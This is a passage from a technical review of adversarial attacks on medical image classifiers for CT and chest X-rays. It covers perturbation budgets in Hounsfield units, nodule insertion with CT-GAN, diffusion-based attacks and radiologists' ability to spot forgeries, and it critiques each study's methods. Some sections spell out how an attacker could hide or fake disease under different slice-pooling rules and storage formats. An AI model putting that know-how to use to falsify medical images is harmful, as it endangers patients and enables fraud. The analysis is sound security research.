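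The attack also requires access to the probabilities for all classes. Koga and Takemoto did not test a classifier that returns only its final answer. They focused on probabilities because clinicians may need them to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, which would make a medical system more likely to display them.

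## How do the attacks work on CT classifiers?

FGSM and PGD use the same formulas on CT classifiers as on chest X-ray classifiers, and changing each pixel by a few units can be enough to reverse a prediction. The CT experiments are narrower, however, because most test binary classification of a single slice or a small region of lung. They therefore provide little evidence about whether an attacker can choose among several wrong classes.

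### From Hounsfield units to the network's input

The brightness of a radiograph has no fixed physical meaning, but a CT value does. The scanner measures how strongly each small block of tissue, or voxel, weakens the X-ray beam. It then converts this attenuation μ to Hounsfield units (HU):

$$h = 1000\cdot\frac{\mu-\mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}}-\mu_{\text{air}}}$$

On the Hounsfield unit (HU) scale, water is 0 and air is −1000. Aerated lung is roughly −900 to −700, and most soft tissue is between 20 and 70. Scanners usually store these values as whole numbers over a range of about 4,096 HU.

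A screen cannot show that whole range with useful contrast, so radiologists pick a window, which is a part of the range that they stretch from black to white. Many classifiers take in windowed images too. With a window of centre *c* and width *w*, the network receives

$$u = \min\Big(1,\;\max\Big(0,\;\frac{h-(c-w/2)}{w}\Big)\Big)$$

A common lung window has a centre of −600 HU and a width of 1,500 HU, so it runs from −1,350 to 150 HU. A mediastinal window, used to view the heart and surrounding tissue, might have a centre of 40 HU and a width of 400 HU, and run from −160 to 240 HU.

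When an attacker alters the scan itself, the perturbation passes through this window before it reaches the network. A change of one HU within the window changes the network's input by 1/*w*, but voxels outside it become pure black or pure white, so a small change to them has no effect. For example, aerated lung is black in the mediastinal window, so an attacker gains nothing by changing it by a few HU. FGSM leaves these voxels unchanged because their gradient is zero.

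The attacker must also know which window the software applies. In the lung window above, a perturbation of 6 HU has a size of 0.004. In the mediastinal window, it would be almost four times as large in soft tissue and would disappear in the lung.

### What a budget of 0.004 means in Hounsfield units

A perturbation budget on the 0-to-1 scale, multiplied by the width of the window, gives the budget in Hounsfield units (HU). The lung window is 1,500 HU wide, so a budget of 0.004 is 6 HU. Ordinary noise in a low-dose chest CT often shifts a voxel by more than that.

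| Budget (scale 0 to 1) | Lung window, 1,500 HU | Mediastinal window, 400 HU | Full range, 4,096 HU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.45 HU | 0.12 HU | 1.2 HU |
| 0.001 | 1.5 HU | 0.4 HU | 4.1 HU |
| 0.004 | 6 HU | 1.6 HU | 16 HU |
| 8/255 | 47 HU | 12.5 HU | 129 HU |

A perturbation of 6 HU survives rounding when the scan is stored in whole units. FGSM moves almost every voxel by exactly 6 HU, so rounding changes nothing. PGD leaves some voxels at fractional values, and rounding shifts those by at most 0.5 HU, a twelfth of the budget. In the mediastinal window, the budget is 1.6 HU, so the attacker has to round down to 1, which leaves more than a third of it unused, or up to 2, which exceeds it. Any change smaller than 0.5 HU rounds back to the original value.

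An ordinary 8-bit picture stores the windowed slice more coarsely, with each grey level covering 5.9 HU of the lung window. A perturbation with a budget of 0.004 can reach 1.02 grey levels, just enough to remain after rounding, but one with a budget of 0.001 reaches only about a quarter of a grey level and is rounded away completely.

These figures assume that the attacker perturbs the stored voxels. Researchers usually perturb the network's input instead, after the scan has been cropped and resized, and keep the result in memory at full precision. Their smallest successful perturbations may therefore be impossible to save in a hospital's image files.

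### Slices, volumes and scan-level answers

A CT slice has at least 512 by 512 pixels, or 262,144 values. A cube of 64 voxels on each side has the same number, and a scan of 300 slices has about 79 million. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that, in a linear model, the effect of a fixed change per pixel grows with the number of pixels. By that argument, the same change per voxel should have a larger effect on a full scan than on a single slice. How much this helps an attacker in practice depends on how the network spreads its weights over the extra voxels.

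The size of a CT scan is an obstacle to single-pixel attacks. One slice with 4,096 possible values per pixel has about a billion possible single-pixel changes, compared with 13 million for the 224 by 224 X-rays that Tsai and colleagues attacked.

A classifier that reads single slices has to pool their scores into one diagnosis per scan, and the pooling rule determines which attack is easy. Suppose that a scan has 200 slices and the disease shows on 40 of them. The classifier gives a score of 0.9 to each slice with disease and 0.05 to each slice without it, and a successful attack on a slice changes its score from one value to the other.

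| Rule for calling the scan diseased | Slices to alter to hide the disease | Slices to alter to fake it in a healthy scan |
|---|---|---|
| Highest slice score above 0.5 | 40 | 1 |
| Average slice score above 0.15 | 17 | 24 |

Under the highest-score rule, a dishonest clinic needs the attack to succeed on only one of 200 slices, while someone hiding disease needs it to succeed on all 40. If the attack worked on 95% of slices and failures were independent, it would hide the disease in only 13% of scans. Neighbouring slices look alike, so failures would probably cluster and the success rate would be higher.

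The highest-score rule also complicates the search for a perturbation. The scan's score depends only on its highest-scoring slice, so the gradient is zero for all the others, and PGD lowers one slice's score at a time. An attacker can avoid this by minimizing the sum of the losses for all the diseased slices.

The experiments below measure success per slice, nodule or cube, so their rates cannot be read directly as rates per patient.

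### Lung nodules

*Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Umrao and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned a pretrained VGG16 to classify lung nodules, small rounded spots that may or may not be cancer, as malignant or benign. It used 2,600 nodules from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans, and kept a third of them for testing. VGG16 takes two-dimensional images, so each nodule was entered as a cropped slice. The attacks were untargeted, but with only two classes this is equivalent to a targeted attack. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the CT images, which was 75.41% before any attack.

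| Budget (scale 0 to 1) | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51.98% | 44.99% | 41.84% |
| 0.002 | 34.62% | 27.74% | 26.92% |
| 0.004 | 31.12% | 25.87% | 25.64% |
| 0.006 | 31.59% | 25.76% | 25.64% |

Accuracy under attack was 25.64%, probably because the attack reversed almost every answer, including the wrong ones, and not because the classifier resisted it on a quarter of the images. An attack that starts from the classifier's own answers also corrects its mistakes, so if it always succeeds, accuracy falls only to the clean error rate, which was 24.59% here.

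Results for the other two classifiers in the study support this reading. The lowest accuracy under attack equaled the clean error rate on both mammograms (23.57%) and brain MRI (6.36%). If the attack on CT worked in the same way, it changed about 99% of the answers at a budget of 0.004. In that case, CT was not more robust than MRI. Its accuracy under attack was higher (25.64% versus 6.36%) because the MRI classifier had fewer mistakes for the attack to correct.

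Joel and colleagues also looked for the images that changed class most easily, and found that a fifth of the CT test images did so at perturbation budgets below 0.0003. In a lung window 1,500 HU wide, that is less than half a Hounsfield unit, so storing the images in whole units would erase the perturbation. This conversion is only indicative, because the study doesn't specify a window where it describes its image preparation.

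Removing the sensitive fifth of the images raised accuracy on clean images from 75.41% to 81.31%. The classifier must therefore have been right on only about 52% of the removed images, which is close to chance. Many of the easiest attack successes were on nodules that the classifier could not reliably classify even without an attack.

The researchers conclude that medical classifiers are more vulnerable than ordinary ones. At a budget of 0.004, PGD barely affected a classifier of handwritten digits and lowered the accuracy of one for small colour photographs from 86.1% to 71.9%, a much smaller loss than on CT. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of using medical images. The photographs and digits are only about 30 pixels wide, so if the CT crops were larger, the attacker had more pixels to change in them. The digit classifier was also 99% accurate, so few of its images can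 have been close to a decision boundary.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Understanding Systems*, Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2020) attacked three convolutional networks that predicted whether nodules from the NLST screening trial were malignant, another two-class task.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.1% | 46.4% | 72.15% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 39.24% | 73% |
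| 3 | 76% | 39.71% | 73% |

Other papers quote a loss of 36% for FGSM, which fits two of the networks, but the third lost 29 percentage points. FGSM reversed the classification of at least 38% of the nodules that the first network had classified correctly, and at least 48% for each of the other two. The one-pixel attack reversed at least 3% to 4%.

The abstract does not give the perturbation budget or specify whether the networks took slices or volumes as input, so the difference between these FGSM results and those of Joel and colleagues cannot be attributed to the data or the networks. Both groups' classifiers were wrong on about a quarter of clean images. A classifier accurate enough for clinical use might be harder to attack, but neither study tests this.

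### COVID-19 on CT slices

During the pandemic, researchers trained many classifiers to recognise COVID-19 on single CT slices. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, by Apostolidis and Papakostas, summarises an experiment by Pal and colleagues (2021), who used FGSM, which is untargeted in its usual form, against VGG16 and Inception v3 on both X-rays and CT. Accuracy fell by up to 90% on VGG16 and up to 63% on Inception v3, but the summary does not separate the results for X-rays and CT. These figures are probably in percentage points, since the summary uses points for the loss in a separate study by Paul and colleagues. If so, VGG16 classified at most 10% of images correctly in the worst setting, which is close to a complete reversal on a yes-or-no question.

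Hospitals can hide a patient's details in an image as an invisible watermark. Apostolidis and Papakostas tested whether the watermark can mislead a classifier, using a public set of 2,481 CT slices labeled COVID-19 or not. Their attack is untargeted and uses no gradients. They tried 81 positions for each watermark and reported the most harmful one, so the results apply to an attacker who can test many versions on the classifier, not to a hospital that places its watermark without considering the classifier.

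In Apostolidis and Papakostas's study, CT was the most vulnerable of the three image types. The weakest watermark lowered the accuracy of one network, MobileNetV2, by 12.2%, and stronger ones lowered the networks' accuracy by almost 50%. The paper's conclusion gives a maximum of 41%, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Apostolidis and Papakostas find CT's vulnerability surprising, because a task with two classes should be easier than one with three or four. The watermark may have made the networks assign every slice to the same class. The two classes in this collection are almost equal in size, so a nearly perfect network that began giving every slice the same answer would lose about 50 points.

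Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Diagnosis*, used the same collection for untargeted attacks on two small vision transformers. The attacks ran for 10 steps and could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the intensity range. The paper doesn't give the window width of its lung-window slices, but at 1,500 HU this limit would equal 47 HU, about eight times what Joel and colleagues needed.

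The published tables cover only CT classifiers that the researchers had trained to resist attacks, not ordinary ones. The measured accuracy of these classifiers depended heavily on the attack. One classifier's accuracy was 84.5% on clean slices, 41.9% under PGD, and 15.5% under AutoAttack, a set of attacks that choose their own step sizes. Testing with PGD alone would have overestimated that classifier's accuracy under attack by at least 26 points.

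### Five grades of severity

Xiang and colleagues also attacked a five-class classifier. They used MosMed, a collection of 1,110 chest CT scans graded by how much of the lung is infected: none, up to 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or more than 75%. The scans are three-dimensional, but the network took 224-by-224-pixel images, so this too was an attack on slices. They used untargeted PGD with 5 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

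The paper reports the specificity for each grade, which is the share of images from outside the grade that the classifier does not assign to it. The specificity for "healthy" therefore shows how many diseased images were labelled healthy. The table compares three defended classifiers. One used ordinary adversarial training. Another used TRADES, which also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. The third used CAP, the paper's proposed method, which steers the network's attention towards the outline of the lungs.

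| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Diseased images labeled healthy, clean | Diseased images labeled healthy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.1% | 80.9% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| TRADES | 94.3% | 79.7% | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| CAP | 93.3% | 85.6% | 1.7% | 5.0% |

After adversarial training, the classifier was wrong on 19.1% of attacked images. About 60% of the errors were "up to 25%", the largest grade, and only about a fifth were "healthy". This attack would have been little help to someone trying to hide an infection. However, the search was not targeted at "healthy", so a targeted attack with the same budget could exceed 5.4%.

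There is little evidence on targeted attacks against CT classifiers. The nodule studies had two classes and this five-class experiment was untargeted, so none of the CT experiments described here measured how often a classifier with three or more classes outputs the attacker's chosen class. The COVID-Net results include this measurement for chest X-rays, but radiographs and CT slices differ too much for the rates to apply to CT.

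A CT classifier can lose most of its accuracy when the window changes. In the same experiment, Xiang and colleagues trained the networks on lung windows and tested them on mediastinal windows of the MosMed scans. Without any attack, the accuracy of the TRADES classifier fell from 94.3% to 26.2%, and that of the classifier with ordinary adversarial training fell from 88.1% to 13.7%. PGD on lung windows had lowered their accuracy by only 15 and 7 points, respectively. An attacker who could switch the window would not need an adversarial example, although a person looking at the image would notice the difference.

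CAP kept an accuracy of 61.2% on mediastinal windows, which the researchers present as a narrower gap. But it put nearly all the images in the grade "up to 25%", and a program that always gave that grade would score about the same, because about 62% of the images belong there.

Smaller differences between scanners also matter. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes CT models as highly sensitive to the radiation dose, the timing of the contrast agent and the reconstruction kernel, which controls how sharp or smooth the image is. A perturbation built on one hospital's scans might therefore be less effective on another's.

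### Attacks on volumes

Liu, Setio and colleagues (2020), in *No Surprises*, attacked the second network in a two-stage lung nodule detector to collect difficult training examples for it. The first stage proposes many possible nodules in the scan, and the second classifies each one as a nodule or not. The second network's input is a cube of the scan measuring 64 voxels (40 mm) on each side.

One study used projected gradient descent (PGD) both to hide nodules and to produce false alarms. To hide a nodule, it perturbed all the voxels of a cube containing one so as to raise the loss for the correct answer. A small perturbation easily made the network miss most nodules. To produce a false alarm, it started from a cube of random noise and adjusted it until the network reported a nodule, although the result showed no recognisable pattern. Because the network has only two possible answers, each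 attack is both targeted and untargeted. The false alarms are less relevant to fraud than they may seem, because a cube of noise doesn't look like lung.

An attacker can hide a nodule from the whole detector by fooling either of its two stages, but to fake one, the attacker needs a location that passes both. Passing the first stage is probably not hard, because it is designed to propose too many locations. The tests allowed 100 per scan, far more than the number of nodules most patients have.

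Their third attack changes the shape of a nodule instead of adding noise. A generator network *G* turns a list of numbers *z* into an artificial nodule, which the software blends into a cube *x* of real lung. PGD then searches for a small change δ to the list that makes the detector *f* miss the nodule:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le 0.15}\; L\big(f(G(z+\delta)\oplus x),\,1\big)$$

Here ⊕ stands for the blending, and *L* is the loss for the answer "nodule", coded as 1. The search takes 20 steps of size 0.05. The limit of 0.15 applies to the list of numbers and has no equivalent in Hounsfield units. The nodule looks much the same after the search, so a radiologist would still see it, but the detector's confidence drops sharply.

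Other work on volumes addresses different tasks or is still planned. *Attention-guided single-voxel attacks for 3-dimensional neural networks* covers networks that outline structures on post-mortem CT, not diagnostic ones. The National Cancer Institute lists a project on whether networks that process a whole chest CT at once have the same weaknesses as photograph classifiers.

### Adding or removing a nodule

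An attacker can also change whether a scan shows disease. Mirsky and colleagues' *CT-GAN* (2019) is a system that adds lung cancers to CT scans or removes them. It uses two generative adversarial networks, each with one part that learns to produce images and another that learns to tell them from real ones. Both networks fill in the missing part of a cube of 32 voxels on each side so that the new tissue blends realistically into the surrounding lung.

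The network that adds cancer was trained on nodules at least 10 mm across, a size at which doctors usually order a follow-up scan. The network that removes cancer was trained on benign nodules smaller than 3 mm, so it replaces a large nodule with tissue that contains at most a tiny harmless one.

The perturbation is very large by the usual measure. Turning aerated lung into a solid nodule raises a voxel by about 900 HU, 150 times the 6 HU in the worked conversion. But the change is confined to the cube, whose 32,768 voxels make up about 0.04% of a 300-slice scan.

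A forged scan is not an adversarial example, because its diagnostic content has changed. If a classifier reports cancer on a scan with a forged tumour, its output is correct for that image. The forger needs no access to a classifier, and training a classifier to resist faint noise would not prevent the attack. The attack is targeted in the everyday sense that the forger chooses the diagnosis, and it is also meant to fool radiologists. Radiology Today reports that the researchers tested it by hiring three radiologists to diagnose 70 tampered and 30 authentic scans.

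## Can an attack take a form other than faint noise, and do clinicians notice?

An attacker can also mislead a classifier by making an X-ray unevenly bright, redrawing it with an image generator or hiding a watermark in it. Such changes can alter pixel values by large amounts and still look natural. Few researchers have studied how clinicians judge the altered images.

### Why a small change can look wrong and a large one natural

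If a patient stands two millimetres further to the left, the chest moves by about one pixel on a 224 by 224 image. Along the edge of the heart, where dark lung meets bright tissue, some pixels may change by 100 grey levels. That change is far larger than any normal perturbation budget allows, yet a radiologist would read both images the same way.

An FGSM perturbation of 8 grey levels is much smaller by that measure, but it brightens and darkens neighbouring pixels in a pattern unrelated to the patient's anatomy or the X-ray machine. Bortsova and colleagues could see perturbations of about 2.5 grey levels on chest X-rays.

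### Three similarity scores

Researchers therefore often add a score that is meant to reflect how similar two images look. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the same small window in both images:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two windows, and the small constants prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

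Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) measures how far apart two images' features are inside a neural network. Its developers fitted it to people's judgements of everyday pictures. A score of 0 means no difference.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections instead of two images. It takes the features that an Inception network computes for each collection, and compares their means *m* and covariances Σ:

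$$\text{FID}=\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

None of these scores shows that the diagnosis is unchanged. Suppose an attacker erases a nodule 7 pixels wide from a 224 by 224 pixel X-ray, and SSIM uses 11 by 11 windows. The change touches only 0.6% of the windows, so even if SSIM fell to zero in all of those, the average would still be 0.994. FID can miss even more, since it would be exactly 0 if the X-rays in a collection were shuffled so that every patient received someone else's. LPIPS reflects what people notice in everyday pictures, so it may miss the thin line that marks a collapsed lung.

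### An attack that redraws the X-ray

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, from August 2026, uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from a noisy image and removes the noise under the guidance of a text prompt. The prompt is "chest X-ray image of *t* pathology", where *t* is a made-up word whose meaning the attack learns. The attack works as follows:

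1. Compress the patient's X-ray into a smaller grid of numbers, *z*.
2. Mix in random noise *n* to get $\tilde z=\sqrt{\alpha}\,z+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,n$.
3. Convert the prompt into a list of numbers with a text encoder.
4. Let the generator estimate the noise from $\tilde z$ and the prompt, subtract its estimate $\hat n$, and turn the result back into an X-ray.
5. Submit that X-ray to the classifier, and adjust the made-up word and the text encoder so that the classifier's answer moves towards an error. Repeat from step 3.

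The generator and the classifier are frozen, which means that their weights never change. The attacker still needs the classifier's gradients, so this is a white-box attack. Steps 2 and 4 combine into

$$\hat z = z+\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\,(n-\hat n)$$

If the generator estimated the noise perfectly, the X-ray would come out unchanged, apart from small losses from compression. So the prompt can change the image only through the generator's errors. The more noise the attacker adds (the lower α is), the more those errors affect the image. The paper does not report the noise level.

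The attack has no pixel budget. Among the versions that succeed, it keeps the one with the smallest squared pixel difference from the original.

The paper defines a successful attack differently for each of two tasks. When the classifier detects only atelectasis, the attack must make its yes-or-no answer wrong, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. When the classifier has fifteen labels, the attack must make it miss every true finding, whether or not its other answers change. The table gives AUROC for three networks on each task.

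| Attack | DenseNet, one disease | ResNet, one disease | EfficientNet, one disease | DenseNet, many | ResNet, many | EfficientNet, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| FGSM | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| PGD | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

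The diffusion attack lowered AUROC most in every column, and its images also scored best for similarity:

| Attack | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | FID (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.52 | 0.81 | 146 |
| PGD | 0.81 | 0.61 | 86 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.85 | 0.24 | 63 |
| Diffusion | 0.91 | 0.17 | 51 |

The attacker does not control which label replaces a true finding. On one X-ray labeled "effusion", the diffusion attack changed a classifier's prediction to "emphysema", while the older FGSM and PGD attacks changed it to "no finding". For that image, FGSM or PGD would have better suited an insurer that wanted a clean report.

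### Is the diffusion attack really stronger?

The comparison depends on PGD and Carlini–Wagner results that are suspiciously weak. On the ResNet for atelectasis, PGD lowered AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745, a smaller drop than FGSM caused, whereas PGD lowered the AUROC of Finlayson and colleagues' classifier to 0. The 2026 paper does not state PGD's budget, step size or number of steps.

A tiny perturbation budget is unlikely to explain PGD's result, because the paper describes the noise as visible and SSIM fell to 0.81. Carlini–Wagner's result is also odd. The attack normally needs only a very small change, but here it altered the images visibly, as measured by SSIM, and still left the ResNet with an AUROC of 0.69. Both attacks were probably badly tuned or followed the wrong gradients.

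The paper also has no control for the redrawing itself. Compressing an X-ray, adding noise and rebuilding it might lower AUROC even with an ordinary prompt, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the learned word.

Selection could also have biased the AUROC figures, because the researchers report keeping "successful adversarial samples" for later evaluation. If the figures covered only those samples, every diseased image in the atelectasis task would score below 0.5 and every healthy one above it, and AUROC would be 0. The published values are much higher, so the researchers must have scored failed attacks too, unless they used a different classifier for the final test.

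The same reasoning limits how often the attack can have succeeded. If a share $s_d$ of diseased images and a share $s_h$ of healthy images get the wrong answer, every pair made from those two groups is in the wrong order, so

$$\text{AUROC}\le 1-s_d\,s_h$$

For the ResNet's 0.565, the two shares multiply to at most 0.435, so at least one of them is 66% or lower. The paper does not report a success rate.

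### What the clinician saw

The paper's strongest evidence of realism is that a clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of the multi-disease images. The results section discusses the first figure, but the second appears only in the abstract.

The reading therefore changed for about a quarter of the multi-disease images. These are not clean adversarial examples, because if the attack removed the signs of an effusion, a classifier that no longer reports one is correct about the altered image.

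Some of the readings may have changed even if the X-rays had not been altered, because radiologists do not always give the same answer when they read an X-ray twice. A long list of diseases leaves more room for a different answer. A second reading of unaltered X-rays would have measured this, but the paper does not report one.

It also does not give the number of images. The two percentages could come from as few as 49 and 42 images. With only 42 images, the true share of changed multi-disease readings could range from about 15% to 40%. The researchers call this an initial assessment and recommend a study with several radiologists.

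### Defences against the diffusion attack

The paper tested four defences, apparently on the multi-disease EfficientNet, since the undefended scores match. One blurs the image slightly before classification, and another compresses it as a JPEG. The other two retrain the classifier with adversarial examples, in proportions of 50% and 75%.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
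| None | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
| Blurring | 0.536 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.465 |
| Adversarial training, 50% | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.494 |
| Adversarial training, 75% | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

Blurring raised AUROC by about 0.01 under both FGSM and the diffusion attack, and JPEG compression helped more against the diffusion attack than against FGSM. These results do not support the paper's claim that blurring and compression can remove pixel noise but not the more coherent changes made by a generator. The diffusion attack remained the most damaging mainly because its AUROC was already the lowest before either defense was applied.

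Adversarial training helped most, but an AUROC of 0.536 is still close to chance. The paper does not report how the retrained classifier did on clean images, or whether the researchers rebuilt the attack against it. If they reused the old adversarial examples, the defence would look better than it is.

### Uneven brightness

Slightly uneven X-ray beams can make one part of an image a little brighter than another. Radiologists' software and many researchers treat this as a bias field, a smooth pattern *B* that multiplies the true image. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020) turned the bias field into an untargeted attack in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*.

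Taking logarithms (marked with hats) changes the multiplication into an addition, so an attacker could run PGD on $\hat B$. But if every pixel of $\hat B$ can vary freely, the result looks like noise again. Tian and colleagues instead build the field from a polynomial in the pixel's coordinates, with 55 coefficients *a* by the paper's count. A grid of 16 by 16 control points θ can then bend the field a little. The attack maximises

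$$J(\hat x+\hat B(a,\theta),\,y)-\lambda_a\lVert a\rVert_1-\lambda_\theta\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_1$$

The first term is the classifier's loss. The other two keep the polynomial simple and the control points near their starting positions $\theta_0$.

The group attacked three networks that separate pneumonia from normal X-rays and are 88% to 89% accurate on clean images. The table gives success rates for the bias field attack and for BIM, which had a budget of 0.1 (about 25 grey levels).

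| Built on | White-box, BIM | White-box, bias field | Transfer, BIM | Transfer, bias field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 38.7% | 0–0.4% | 7.6–14.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% | 34.5% | 0.4–0.5% | 6.0–7.8% |
| MobileNet | 100% | 33.5% | 0% | 19.0–20.1% |

Restricting the attack to smooth fields eliminated almost two-thirds of its white-box successes. BIM's 100% success rate also makes the weak PGD results in the diffusion paper harder to believe, because BIM and PGD use nearly the same update.

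Tian and colleagues suggest that smooth fields transfer better because they expose weaknesses common to all three networks. That is plausible, but BIM's transfer is strangely poor for so large a budget. The group ran BIM with the default settings of Foolbox, a software library, and the attack may have stopped as soon as the first network erred. The group also did not test random bias fields of the same strength, so it is hard to tell whether the optimisation mattered or whether any uneven brightness would have misled the classifiers as often.

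The broadest patterns accounted for much of the attack's success. When the researchers removed the lowest-order terms of the polynomial, which produce these patterns, the success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 38.3% to 18.8%. On average, the top and bottom of the X-ray mattered most.

No clinician judged these images. Tian and colleagues instead used BRISQUE, which estimates an image's quality without comparing it with an original. Lower scores are better, and on ResNet-50 the bias field scored 28.6 and BIM scored 30.0. This small gap is weak evidence that the bias-field images look like real X-rays and the BIM images do not.

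### X-rays generated from edited reports

*CoRPA* starts from the radiologist's written report. Its researchers, who include a radiologist, defined 17 clinical concepts, such as "effusion" or "enlarged heart", and recorded which ones each report mentions. The attack changes that list and adds or removes sentences in the report to match. A version of Stable Diffusion trained on chest X-rays then generates a new X-ray from the edited report.

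Some edits stay within one disease, for example by replacing one sign of an effusion with another. These succeed if they change the classifier's answer. Other edits add a second disease, and these succeed unless the classifier ranks the original and added diseases as the top two of its six labels. Across seven networks, the success rates were 47.3% for edits within a disease, 88.2% for added diseases and 80.1% overall.

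These rates do not measure adversarial examples in the sense used for FGSM or PGD. The generator does not take the patient's X-ray as input, so it produces an image of a different chest, and an added disease changes the diagnosis. The attack also does not use the classifier's output to guide its edits.

The 88.2% also has a very high baseline. A program that ranked the six labels at random would put the right two on top only once in 15 tries, so the attack would appear to succeed 93.3% of the time. More than half of the images with an added disease came from healthy patients. For those images, the stated rule counted the classifier as wrong if it reported the new disease but left "healthy" out of its top two.

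The classifiers' average AUROC on the generated X-rays was only 0.52 to 0.55, possibly because the classifiers could not accurately classify any of the generator's images. X-rays made from unedited reports would have tested this, but the paper includes none. Also, no clinician checked whether the images showed the diseases in the text.

### Watermarks

*Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* also tested watermarks on chest X-rays labeled normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. As on CT, the results are for the most harmful watermark position.

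| Network | Clean accuracy | Weakest watermark (SSIM 0.994) | Strongest watermark (SSIM 0.79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 96.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| DenseNet-201 | 96.2% | 95.5% | 82.1% |
| DenseNet-169 | 95.9% | 95.3% | 80.3% |

A watermark too weak to notice therefore did little harm on X-rays. The paper stresses that PGD lowered accuracy to 79.8% only at an SSIM of 0.44, while a watermark lowered it to 82% at an SSIM of 0.80. But SSIM averages over the whole image, a watermark changes only one area, and no human reader checked the images. If the most harmful position is over the diseased part of the lung, SSIM could stay high even when the watermark damages the area a radiologist needs to see.

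### Do radiologists notice?

A clinician can fail to notice an attack by giving the diagnosis the forger wanted or by believing that an altered image is real. In the *CT-GAN* experiment, which tested diagnosis, three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added cancer and called 94% of the patients whose cancer had been erased from the scan healthy. After the researchers warned them about the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancer and 87% of those with erased cancer. A lung-cancer screening network misdiagnosed all the tampered scans.

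The most complete test of whether radiologists can recognise altered images used mammograms, so its rates may not apply to chest X-rays or CT. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used generative adversarial networks to add breast cancer to mammograms or remove it. The altered images fooled a classifier in 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right. It labelled 95.5% of the images with cancer removed as healthy, and 65.5% of the healthy images with cancer added as cancerous.

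Five breast radiologists then labeled each of 436 mammograms, half of them altered, "real", "fake" or "unsure". After studying 100 pairs of real and altered images, they labeled 440 new mammograms.

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes caught, before training | Real images accepted, before | Fakes caught, after training | Real images accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
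| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the four more experienced readers to recognise fakes with little loss of accuracy on real images. The table supports this clearly only for reader 3. Someone who guesses will reject about the same share of real images as of fakes, so the percentage of fakes caught and the percentage of real images accepted will add up to about 100. Reader 2's total was 116 before training and 114 after it, so this reader had become more suspicious but no better at telling the images apart. Reader 5 was close to guessing both before and after training.

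The radiologists did not diagnose the mammograms, and the edits changed what the images showed. Zhou and colleagues argue that faint noise would be easier to catch, because the classifier's answer would not match an image that looks unchanged to a radiologist. That check is missing when an insurer's software approves a claim before any radiologist has seen the image.

Generated chest X-rays are also hard to recognise. AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?* describes a test in which 17 radiologists from six countries viewed chest X-rays, half of them real and half made by the image generator RoentGen. Their accuracy ranged from 62% to 78% and was unrelated to their years of experience, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). The RoentGen images were entirely synthetic and were not designed to fool a classifier.

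In all these recognition tests, about half of the images were fake, a far higher share than a hospital would see. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, even the best reader in Zhou and colleagues' study, reader 4, would wrongly flag about 60 real images as fake for every 1,000 examined, and only about one flag in 85 would be correct.

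## Do attacks still succeed against detectors and hardened classifiers?

A separate program can recognise most standard adversarial examples, and a classifier trained on such examples resists small perturbations much better than an ordinary one. But most tests of detectors used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and the tests on multi-label chest X-ray classifiers do not show whether an attacker could still make the classifier output a chosen diagnosis.

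### Attacks smaller than one grey level

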